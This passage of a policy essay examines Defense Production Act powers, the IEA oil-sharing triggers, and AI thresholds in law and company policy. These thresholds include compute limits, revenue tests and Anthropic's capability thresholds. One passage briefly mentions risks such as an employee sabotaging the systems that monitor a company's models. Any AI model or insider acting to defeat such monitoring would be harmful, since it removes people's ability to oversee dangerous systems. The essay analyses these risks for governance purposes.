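| Allocation (Title I) | Decide who gets materials, services or facilities | The same, with a stricter test for controlling a whole civilian market |
| Expansion (Title III) | Lend, guarantee loans, buy or subsidise | That the product is essential and industry will not supply it in time unaided |
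| Voluntary agreements (Title VII) | Let competitors plan together, with a defence against antitrust claims | That conditions may pose a "direct threat" to national defense |
| Information (Title VII) | Demand records and reports from companies | That this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act |

Suppose a factory makes 100 valves a week and has promised its next 400 to a shipping company. A Navy contractor then places a priority-rated order for 200, due in two weeks. The factory must fill that order first, so the shipping company waits up to two weeks longer. The shipping company cannot win damages for the delay, because the act protects companies that comply. The factory must also put the rating on its own orders for steel, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

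The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 priority-rated orders a year, in peace as well as war, without anyone first declaring an emergency. By contrast, the government has barely used its power to allocate materials since the Korean War, when it divided aluminium, copper and other metals between military and civilian users, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship.

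In June 2026 President Trump made the finding required for voluntary agreements, so that weapons makers could work together on shortages of rocket motors and guidance systems. In his memorandum, quoted in Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026), he found that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat". This test is easy to meet because the threat only has to be possible.

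### What counts as national defense

The act defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and aid to foreign militaries. Congress added preparation for natural disasters and other emergencies in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how presidents of both parties have used this broad definition. Biden invoked the act for clean-energy technology, and Trump has invoked it for minerals, natural gas and the electricity grid.

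In October 2026 the Energy Department offered $42 million towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Earlier it had set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that officials announced several such projects alongside Republican candidates shortly before the midterm elections. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under both parties.

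The administration's defence is stronger than the timing of the election suggests. Armed forces need fuel and electricity, Congress included energy in the Act's definition of national defence, and the money comes from $1 billion that Republicans in Congress provided. But almost any large industrial project would pass the same test.

Title III has some firmer limits. For purchases and subsidies, the president must personally sign a finding, and spending above $50 million on one shortfall needs an act of Congress. He can waive both requirements during a national emergency, or if he decides that a shortage would severely impair national defense. Trump used the waiver for his energy findings in April 2026, and Biden used it in 2023. Congress's control of funding is a more reliable limit, since the president cannot subsidise a factory until Congress has provided the money. It has provided at least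 $13.1 billion since the 2020 fiscal year.

### Price controls in the Korean War

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Americans remembered the shortages of the Second World War and rushed to buy sugar, tyres and nylon stockings. Congress gave President Truman power over prices and wages on 8 September, but he first relied on voluntary restraint, and the new stabilization agency had few staff to enforce anything stricter. China's entry into the war that autumn set off a second rush. On 26 January 1951 the government froze wages and most prices. Sellers could charge no more than the highest price they had charged between 19 December and 25 January.

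By then consumer prices had risen 6.7 percent since June, and wholesale prices had risen about twice as much. The table shows the change in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index during this episode and the one that began in 1970.

| Period | State of the controls | Rise in consumer prices | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1950 – January 1951 | No general freeze; power available from September | 6.7% | 12% |
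| January 1951 – February 1953 | Freeze, then ceilings | 4.3% | 2% |
| August 1970 – August 1971 | Power available but unused | 4.6% | 5% |
| August – November 1971 | 90-day freeze | 0.2% | 1% |
| November 1971 – January 1973 | Limits on wage and price increases | 4.2% | 4% |
| January 1973 – April 1974 | Looser rules, a second freeze, gradual removal | 12.7% | 10% |
| April 1974 – April 1975 | None on most goods | 10.2% | 10% |

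Sellers who expected a freeze had a reason to raise prices before it, much as traders may sell before a circuit breaker halts the market. A manufacturer that raised its price from $100 in June to $115 in late December could keep charging $115 under the January rule, but its ceiling would have been $100 if it had not raised the price. Some firms probably raised prices for this reason. Car makers announced increases in December 1950, and the agency ordered them to return to their 1 December prices.

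The monthly figures are less clear. Consumer prices rose by about 0.8 percent a month from June to September, by 0.6 percent a month in the two months after the law passed, and by 1.4 percent a month from November to January. If the power's existence alone had pushed prices up, inflation should have sped up in September, when the law passed. It sped up after China intervened, which made both a long war and a price freeze more likely, so the timing doesn't show which of the two expectations raised prices. World prices of rubber, tin and wool also soared, which fear of American price ceilings can hardly explain.

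Congress had foreseen that sellers might raise prices before controls began. The 1950 act required the president, when setting ceilings, to give due consideration to prices from 24 May to 24 June, just before the invasion of South Korea. If ceilings had been based on those prices, sellers would have gained nothing by raising prices in December as a precaution. But many sellers' costs had risen by January, and the agency could not quickly work out a fair ceiling for each of them, so it froze existing prices.

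Inflation fell to about 2 percent a year under the controls, but only partly because of them. Panic buying had also faded, Congress had raised taxes, and in March 1951 the Federal Reserve stopped holding interest rates down for the Treasury. Judged by the price index, the controls were activated late, but they did not linger. President Eisenhower removed them in February and March 1953, and consumer prices did not jump afterwards.

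The controls also led to a constitutional crisis. In 1952 a government board recommended a pay rise for steelworkers, and the companies refused to grant it without a larger price increase than officials would allow. With a strike hours away, Truman seized the mills. He did not use the DPA's standby power to requisition property. His lawyers considered the procedure too slow and cumbersome, and he could not have completed it before the strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to seize the mills.

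### The power President Nixon did not want

In August 1970 a Democratic Congress attached the Economic Stabilization Act to a bill that extended the DPA. The Act let President Nixon control prices, rents, wages and salaries as he "may deem appropriate", without requiring inflation, war or any other condition. Nixon opposed controls and said he did not intend to use the power, but he signed the bill because he wanted the rest of it. Democrats took little political risk, since they could now blame him for rising prices whether he acted or not.

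On 15 August 1971, exactly a year after signing the law, Nixon froze prices, wages and rents for 90 days. In the same broadcast he stopped exchanging dollars for gold with foreign governments and announced a surcharge on imports. The freeze was partly meant to contain the price rises that a weaker dollar might bring, and Nixon also faced re-election the next year. The political situation had changed more than inflation, which was 4.6 percent, down from 5.4 percent in August 1970, when Congress passed the law. A numerical trigger set at the level that had worried Congress would not have activated the controls.

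Unions challenged the law, arguing that it set no limits on the power it granted. A federal court upheld it that October in *Amalgamated Meat Cutters v. Connally*. The judges found an intelligible principle in the law's purpose, its history and an implied duty to be fair. They also relied on the power's short duration, which Congress had already extended more than once.

The surprise announcement gave firms little chance to raise prices first, and prices barely rose during the freeze. Under the milder rules that followed, inflation was about 4 percent a year until January 1973, when Nixon loosened them. Prices then rose quickly, and he imposed a second freeze that June. Many firms had expected one, and some had probably raised prices in advance. The freeze covered the retail price of chicken but not the price of the grain used as feed, so some farmers drowned their chicks instead of raising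 them at a loss.

Most of the controls ended in April 1974, but those on oil lasted until 1981. Some of the inflation of 1973 and 1974 was probably price increases that the controls had only postponed, but surging world food and oil prices also contributed. Congress has since barred the use of the DPA to impose wage or price controls without a new joint resolution, and the section that does so stays in force even when the rest of the act lapses.

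### Ventilators and infant formula

In March 2020 hospitals feared running out of ventilators for COVID-19 patients. Members of Congress urged President Trump to use the DPA, but he preferred voluntary arrangements. On 27 March, eight weeks after the health secretary declared a public health emergency, Trump ordered the health department to make General Motors accept and prioritise a ventilator contract. GM was already preparing a factory in Kokomo, Indiana, with the ventilator maker Ventec, so the order may have changed little.

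The 8 April contract was for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, about $16,300 each. GM was to deliver 6,132 by 1 June and the rest by the end of August. It shipped the first ventilators in April and finished the order around the start of September, broadly on time. But the first wave had peaked in April, and doctors had learned to put fewer patients on ventilators. By early September the health department had more ventilators than it needed and was cancelling the undelivered part of another large order, from Philips.

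If the president had given the order on 31 January and GM had kept to the same schedule, the first 6,132 machines would have arrived by about 6 April, near the peak. An earlier order could therefore have helped, although few people in January knew that ventilators might run short. Even then, most of the 30,000 would have come too late, because the production line did not yet exist and a priority rating can only move an order to the front of an existing one.

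In September 2020 GAO also reported continuing shortages of some protective equipment and testing supplies, which it attributed to limited domestic production and high global demand. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handled many medical supplies, had less practice with the act than the Defense Department, whose procurement staff issue ratings every day. FEMA had to work out how to apply ratings to masks during a pandemic, and it acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A lack of trained staff may have added to confusion among federal agencies.

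Congress gave the Pentagon $1 billion for DPA projects in March 2020. The Pentagon put roughly two-thirds of it into its usual suppliers, such as makers of jet engine parts, rather than medical supplies. It argued that the pandemic had hurt those companies too.

Priority ratings helped vaccine makers obtain materials and factory time, but made it harder for some other patients to get treatment. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon ran short of Tepezza, a treatment for a disease that can damage eyesight, because rated vaccine orders had taken its production slots at a contract manufacturer. The shortage does not make the ratings a mistake, since the vaccines saved far more people, but it shows that an official who issues a rating may not know whose order it will delay.

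President Biden invoked the act for infant formula on 18 May 2022. Abbott had shut a large plant in Michigan three months earlier after bacterial infections in babies who had consumed its formula. The first orders gave Abbott priority for sugar and corn syrup and gave its rival Reckitt priority for filters. The orders may have helped slightly, but the shortage came from the plant's closure, and priority for supplies could not make the plant safe to reopen.

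### The 2023 reporting rule for AI

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied the DPA to AI. It required companies to report to the government if they were training or planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do dangerous things. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ at the time.

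The order did not restrict any model. It relied on Title VII, which lets the president obtain information from any person as necessary or appropriate to "the enforcement or the administration of" the act. Critics, many of them Republicans, disputed how far those words reach and argued that the government was using a defense procurement law to supervise commercial software. On their reading, officials may ask a steel company about its capacity because they might place a rated order for steel, but nobody planned to buy or allocate anything based on an AI company's safety tests.

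Supporters reasonably answered that the Commerce Department had used the same power for decades to survey industries, often when no order was planned. The definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a capable model might help someone attack. Supporters also argued that the government cannot judge whether it needs a technology, or needs protection from it, without knowing what it can do. That argument supports a survey better than permanent reporting, and in September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly.

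No court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had made its proposal final. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. Biden had created it without waiting for Congress, so Trump could end it the same way. The penalties on paper were also weak, with a maximum fine of $10,000 for refusing information under the act, although the act does provide for up to a year in prison.

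### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Biden had used the act to ask AI companies for information. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to control what one of them, Anthropic, supplied. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January Hegseth directed that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

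On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday to agree. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he said the Pentagon would otherwise either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the DPA. Claude was then the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, and an official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now".

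The Pentagon did not carry out the DPA threat. Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped it in favor of the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products. Rozenshtein pointed out that the DPA threat was hard to reconcile with the designation, because the threat treated Claude as essential to national defense and the designation treated it as a danger.

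The legality of an order would have depended on what it demanded. An order for priority access to the service other customers buy would have raised little legal difficulty. If the Pentagon had demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could have argued that it was ordering the same model on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody an unrestricted service. Under the DPA regulations, a company may reject a rated order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but that neither side was certain to win.

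An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend. The retrained model would look like a new product, and it is unclear whether the government can use the act to force a company to make one. The government could have pointed out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts have been sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording, as the Supreme Court was in its tariff ruling four days before Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic might also have argued that forced retraining would violate its freedom of speech, a question no court has settled.

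A company that resists a DPA order risks criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a judge to block the order within days. The risk of penalties gives the government leverage before it issues an order. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, has observed that the availability of such a power can be enough to get a result in negotiations. Anthropic did not give way by the deadline, but a smaller company might have. A count of formal orders would leave out the DPA's use as leverage.

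### Expiry and renewal

Most of the DPA has an expiry date, and Congress has reauthorized it at least 53 times since 1950. The expiry date applies to the law, not to a particular use of it, so the powers can expire while officials still need them. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush had to rely on older statutes to give military orders priority.

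| Date | Status of the act |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most powers lapse |
| November 2025 | Congress revives them until 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | The annual defense act extends them to 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A stopgap spending law extends them to 11 December 2026 |

During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. They could arguably still place rated orders under contracts already rated, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The protection from lawsuits also continued, because it never expires. The short lapse therefore did less damage than the expiry date suggests, although a new supplier could not have joined the system in those weeks.

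The latest extension is one sentence in the stopgap law, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026). In early December 2026 the act was still in force but due to expire within days. Frequent deadlines give Congress regular chances to reconsider the powers, but a short extension inside a spending bill leaves little room to debate them.

A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would extend the act to 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could use its priorities and allocation powers only to address a declared national emergency, major disaster or public health emergency. He would need such a declaration before issuing an order like the one Hegseth threatened, but this might not be much of an obstacle, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own. Read literally, the bill could also halt ordinary priority ratings for submarine parts unless a declared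 emergency covered them, which would give presidents another reason to keep an emergency going.

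## Oil-shortage triggers

A president can issue a Defense Production Act order whenever he considers it necessary for national defense. Sixteen oil-importing countries wanted to leave much less to political judgement when they signed a treaty in Paris on 18 November 1974. If they lost 7 percent of their oil supply, each would have to cut consumption and share what was left. The treaty set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run this scheme. The IEA has since handled several oil crises, including the largest in history, without activating the scheme.

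### The 7 percent rule

When Arab producers cut oil supplies in 1973, the industrial countries could respond together only by unanimous decision, so a single opponent could stop them. According to the IEA's history of its first 20 years, the treaty's drafters therefore gave the first decision to the agency's secretariat, a staff of international civil servants. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the text as amended that year, contains three triggers:

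| Loss, as a share of normal consumption | Consequence |
|---|---|
| At least 7 percent for the whole group | Every member cuts consumption by 7 percent, and members share oil |
| At least 12 percent for the whole group | Every member cuts consumption by 10 percent, and members share oil |
| More than 7 percent for one member | That member absorbs the first 7 percent, and the others supply the rest |

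An expected loss counts as well as an actual one. Members must also hold, at all times, emergency reserves equal to 90 days of net imports.

Once the secretariat finds that a loss has reached a threshold, a committee of member governments checks the data within 48 hours. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, then reviews the finding. The measures take effect unless a special majority votes to stop them. In 1994 that majority required about three-quarters of the members, holding at least 60 percent of the votes, so neither the United States nor the European Union countries could block activation alone. The process takes at most 24 days.

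The treaty's oil measures end in a similar way. They stop when the secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below the threshold, unless a special majority votes to keep them. A government that wants to prolong them must therefore persuade most of the others, whereas an American president can renew a national emergency alone.

### Calculating the loss

The secretariat compares the oil available to members with their average daily consumption over the most recent four quarters for which it has figures. The consumption figure comes from routine statistics, but the supply figure is partly a forecast, based on oil companies' plans and an estimate of how much oil supply the world has lost. If detailed company data are not yet available, the secretariat assumes that members lose the same proportion of their supply as other countries.

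Suppose the members normally use 40 million barrels a day, roughly their consumption in 1979, and a war leaves them with 36 million. They have lost 10 percent, which passes the first threshold (2.8 million barrels a day) but not the second (4.8 million). One member uses 2 million barrels a day, produces none, and has a tenth of the group's total reserve obligation. The figures below are in millions of barrels a day:

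| Step | Whole group | This member |
|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 40.0 | 2.00 |
| Consumption after the 7 percent cut | 37.2 | 1.86 |
| Amount to take from reserves | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Right to other supplies | 36.0 | 1.74 |

If tankers bring this member only 1.6 million barrels a day, members with more than their share owe it another 140,000 a day. Oil companies would try to reroute cargoes voluntarily, and governments could order them to do so if that failed.

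### Sweden's request in 1979

Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978, during its revolution. By March 1979 the International Energy Agency's secretariat had judged that the group as a whole had not lost 7 percent of its oil supply, though some members had. The Governing Board asked members to reduce their demand by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5 percent. It described this as a firm political commitment but not a legal one, and set no quotas for individual countries. Because the target applied only to the group, no country could be held to it, and officials had trouble measuring whether the group was meeting it.

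In May Sweden asked the Board to activate the trigger for a single member, because its shortfall exceeded 7 percent. This was the only formal request in the IEA's first 20 years. The Board found too little support for the request and sent the case back to the secretariat, which attributed the shortfall to a severe winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, technical problems and price controls. Several large oil companies said they were willing to help, these problems eased, and Sweden managed without the scheme.

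The treaty's single-member trigger makes no exception for bad winters or price controls. The other governments could reasonably object to sending oil to a country whose own price ceilings might be driving sellers away, but their objection concerned why Sweden had lost oil, and the trigger depended only on how much it had lost. In June 1980 the IEA's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to members that the scheme was meant for embargoes, wars and natural disasters, not for ordinary market fluctuations, strikes or interruptions that would soon end. The Governing Board's emergency manual required the secretariat to follow this letter when making its findings, which made the trigger more discretionary than a percentage test alone would be.

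More seriously, a loss below the threshold did severe damage. Oil prices doubled during 1979, to between $25 and $30 a barrel, and reached about $40 in late 1980, after war between Iraq and Iran had removed another 4 million barrels a day. Buyers who feared worse shortages competed for extra oil, so prices rose much more than one would expect from the physical loss alone. The trigger measured only lost supply, so it missed the price increases that caused much of the harm. That makes 1979 a missed activation, even though the secretariat applied the group threshold correctly.

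### The turn to stock releases

In 1981 the Governing Board agreed to consider joint action on supply losses below 7 percent, and in 1984 it adopted a procedure for coordinating releases from emergency stocks. Releasing stocks puts oil on the market without anyone having to decide which country's tankers to divert. Governments also controlled far more oil than they had in 1974, and buyers might be less likely to panic if they knew governments would use it.

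Under the treaty, the sharing scheme goes ahead unless governments stop it. The new procedure reversed that default, because a stock release happens only if governments agree to one. In 1995 the Board decided that it would normally consider stock releases and other measures first even when a loss passed 7 percent, which left the treaty's trigger in force but made it a last resort.

Members have agreed on six coordinated releases:

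| Date of decision | Cause | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, including 0.5 million from saving oil and switching fuels |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| 1 March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| 1 April 2022 | The same war | 120 million barrels |
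| 11 March 2026 | War in Iran | 400 million barrels |

In August 1990, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the embargo that followed cut oil supply by 4.3 million barrels a day, but other producers made up most of the loss. The IEA prepared a plan but did not activate it until the coalition's air campaign began on 17 January 1991. The volume in the table is the amount promised under the plan, and buyers may have taken a different amount.

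### Whether the 2026 loss passed 7 percent

The war in Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 million barrels a day, a fifth of the world's oil. Gulf producers had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day by mid-March (Oil & Gas Journal, 2026) and by more than 14 million by May (KeyFacts Energy, 2026). The IEA forecast world demand of about 104 million barrels a day for the year (S&P Global, 2026), so the lost output was nearly 10 percent of world demand in March and more than 13 percent in May.

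These are gross losses for the whole world, whereas the treaty counts the net loss to members. Producers elsewhere pumped more, and before the war forecasters had expected a glut. To keep the world's net loss below 7 percent in May, the extra output and the expected glut would have had to cover almost 7 million barrels a day, which is a lot because most of the world's spare production capacity is in the Gulf. If the secretariat had assumed that members were losing oil in proportion to the world's loss, it would probably have found them over the threshold for part of the spring. But much of the Gulf's oil goes to China and India, which are not full members, so the group's loss may have been smaller. Japan and South Korea are members and buy most of their crude from the Gulf, so either might have met the single-member trigger more easily.

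Less than two weeks into the war, all 32 IEA members agreed to release oil stocks in what the agency called a "collective action". The IEA did not use the sharing scheme. It gave governments a list of ways to save oil but did not order any of them to cut consumption by 7 percent. Asian and Pacific members could supply oil at once, while those in Europe and the Americas would start at the end of March, according to the IEA (2026).

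IEA members had released about 330 million barrels by 15 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That averages 1.5 million barrels a day since the decision, about a ninth of the output that Gulf producers had shut in by May. With diesel at record prices in many markets, members agreed in October to speed up the remaining releases and release diesel first (Abnett and Hansen, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, 2026). Some countries promised more than their original share, so the total should reach about 430 million barrels. Governments still held about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks.

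World demand fell anyway. By August it was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, and more than 115 countries had adopted measures such as energy saving and price support, according to Winston (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations* (2026) judged that the war had barely reduced global growth after six months, and credited falling demand more than reserves or American shale oil. Much of the cut in consumption that the treaty would have required happened without it. High prices probably caused a good part of that cut, and they fall hardest on the people and countries least able to afford fuel. The treaty would have spread the cuts by formula, at least among its members.

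### Gasoline rationing in the United States

The United States needed domestic legal powers to meet the treaty's obligations. A 1975 law required the government to prepare, by June 1976, standby plans for saving energy and rationing gasoline. In March 1979, GAO testified about the plans that the Energy Department had "finally submitted". The House of Representatives rejected the rationing plan that May, while drivers in California queued for fuel.

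Congress then passed the *Emergency Energy Conservation Act of 1979*, which made a rationing plan easier to adopt but hard to use. A new plan would go on standby unless Congress disapproved it within 30 days. To activate it for a domestic shortage, the president had to find that the country had lost, or was likely to lose, 20 percent of its supply, according to a copy of the plan on the website Energy Skeptic. The final *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan* could also take effect if the country needed it to meet its IEA obligations.

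The 20 percent threshold was four times the reduction that IEA members had sought in 1979. A high threshold makes sense for a measure as intrusive as rationing, which would have required the government to issue and police fuel allowances for well over 100 million vehicles. But the shortage that had just caused queues and made Congress act was far too small to trigger the plan. No president ever activated it, and in 1984 the government destroyed the billions of ration coupons it had printed during the first oil crisis.

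A separate power to allocate oil among companies and regions expired in September 1981. Congress passed the Standby Petroleum Allocation Act to replace it. The act would have directed the president to write a regulation for dividing up oil in a severe shortage and keep it ready. President Reagan vetoed the act on 20 March 1982. In his veto message (Reagan Library, 1982), he called the concern about shortages understandable but rejected the assumption that federal control of supplies and prices would produce a fair and orderly response. He wrote that earlier attempts had "actually harmed our citizens and economy".

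The 1979 shortage supports much of his criticism. Federal rules had tied gasoline deliveries to past purchases, so when drivers cancelled country trips and stayed in the city, suppliers could not easily redirect fuel there. Price controls, which had outlasted the rest of President Nixon's programme, gave sellers little reason to correct this. A company that expects to have to share its stocks in a crisis also has less reason to build them up. Still, a president without a prepared regulation may improvise a worse one under pressure, and an unregulated market rations fuel by ability to pay.

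On 24 March the Senate failed to override the veto. The vote was 58 to 36, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 560*, five votes short of two-thirds. In his *Statement on the Senate Vote Sustaining a Veto* (1982), Reagan said the best defences were the market and the public's good sense, and cited greater production and expanded storage.

### What the unused triggers achieved

The record from 1979, 1995 and 2026 suggests that governments avoided the treaty's trigger whenever it came close to applying. They turned Sweden down in 1979, put stock releases ahead of sharing in 1995, and handled the largest supply loss on record by agreement in 2026. If governments expect to work around a threshold, it gives an importing country little assurance that others will send it oil.

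The case for the treaty is that it made the milder measures possible. In December 1980 ministers said their joint steps were meant partly to keep members out of situations that would justify the sharing trigger. The IEA collected emergency data from oil companies in 1979 and 1990 under arrangements made for the sharing scheme, and the 1991 plan was ready before the fighting began. E&E News' *Trump officials scorned IEA. Now it's helping them navigate an oil crisis* reports that in 2026 the administration turned to the IEA within days of the war's start, although the US energy secretary had been attacking the agency for its climate forecasts.

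Much of this evidence comes from the IEA's account of its own work. That account includes the view of the analysts Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, who thought oil companies would probably have run down their stocks in late 1980 without being asked, because storage was full and interest rates were high. The reserves and the regular data also come from duties that apply every day, so they would have helped even without the treaty's 7 percent rule.

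But the rule gives members a reason to keep their oil stocks full. The sharing formula assumes that each country has drawn on the stocks it was supposed to hold, so a country that failed to hold them would receive less oil in a crisis. This penalty works only if governments believe the IEA might apply the formula, and they have less reason to believe it each time they settle a crisis without it.

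## AI triggers already in law and company policy

The oil treaty's 7 percent rule relied on supply and consumption figures that a secretariat could calculate. Lawmakers who wanted a threshold for AI also looked for a number, and most chose the amount of computation used to train a model. AI companies instead based their thresholds on what a model can do.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its test results or number of users, and can change the threshold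 as technology develops.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold as the 2023 federal reporting rule. Its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Element | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Training compute | Training compute and revenue |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million a year |
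| Who decides | Developer notifies; Commission can reject its objections | Developer applies the test to itself |
| Consequence | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| Ending | Developer can ask for reassessment six months after a designation | Main duties end if the previous year's revenue was too low |

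The EU has a second, discretionary trigger for stronger measures. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may demand these steps where "necessary and appropriate", a test almost as broad as the one in the Defense Production Act. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

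Developers can show that they meet their European duties by following a voluntary code of practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the code, developers should define tiers of risk by capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when they will pass it. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, they give officials some time to prepare.

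New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will place similar duties on large developers and give them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois has enacted a comparable law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

None of these state laws lets an official halt a model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven.

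### How a stronger model can stay below the threshold

Suppose a company trains Model A with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over the next year, researchers find ways to get the same performance with a third of the computation. A new company uses them to train Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Compute the old methods would have needed | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
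| Above California's threshold? | Yes | No |

Model B performs like a model trained with twice Model A's computation, yet its developer has no duties under SB 53. The developer can improve Model B's answers further by letting it reason for longer, and this extra computation doesn't count towards the threshold, however much the answers improve. If Model B has 100 billion parameters, it needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500 therefore raises the computation for an answer from roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations.

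In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

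Even counting the computation used in training is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should count when a developer uses one model to write training data for another, restarts a failed run from an earlier point, or uses a lot of computation on an experimental technique that adds nothing. If models start learning continuously while people use them, the distinction between training and use may disappear. Lawmakers could settle each question, but different states might settle them differently, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most convenient counting method.

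Cheaper computation will also bring ordinary models above the threshold, much as a 350-point fall in the Dow came to be just an ordinary bad day. The Commission can raise its threshold itself. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### Covering companies by size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large AI developers, whatever models they make. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold would exclude start-ups. Legislators can track a company's spending more easily than its training methods, which change faster.

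A law that covers the whole company can also deal with dangers that no single model creates. A spy might steal a powerful algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a company's models. Many cheap models working together might be as dangerous as one expensive model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare these risks with those in banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. They also object to laws that apply only when a model has dangerous capabilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

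The banking comparison also shows that rules triggered by size can take effect too late. Silicon Valley Bank grew past a size threshold two years before it failed, and the stricter rules still did not fully apply to it when it failed. A small AI company with a very efficient method could reach a dangerous capability before it spends $1 billion in a year. Spending is a reasonable basis for permanent duties such as reporting and security, but officials can't use it to tell when a particular model has become dangerous.

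Some proposals combine the two approaches. In its June framework for legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It conceded that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models need less computation. Requiring both conditions spares small companies, but it exempts them even when their models exceed the compute threshold. Model B, at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed it, but the newcomer would have no duties if its revenue and research spending were both below the limits.

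### Capability thresholds in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained four capability thresholds. A model would cross one if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross another if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company.

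Anthropic planned to test a model thoroughly whenever it had improved as much as if its training compute had quadrupled, or after six months of smaller improvements. Staff then had to make a convincing case that the model was still well short of each threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed that threshold. The chief executive and an official called the responsible scaling officer made the decision and informed the board. The policy therefore required evidence of safety, whereas regulators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had informally demanded "absolute proof" of a problem before closing it.

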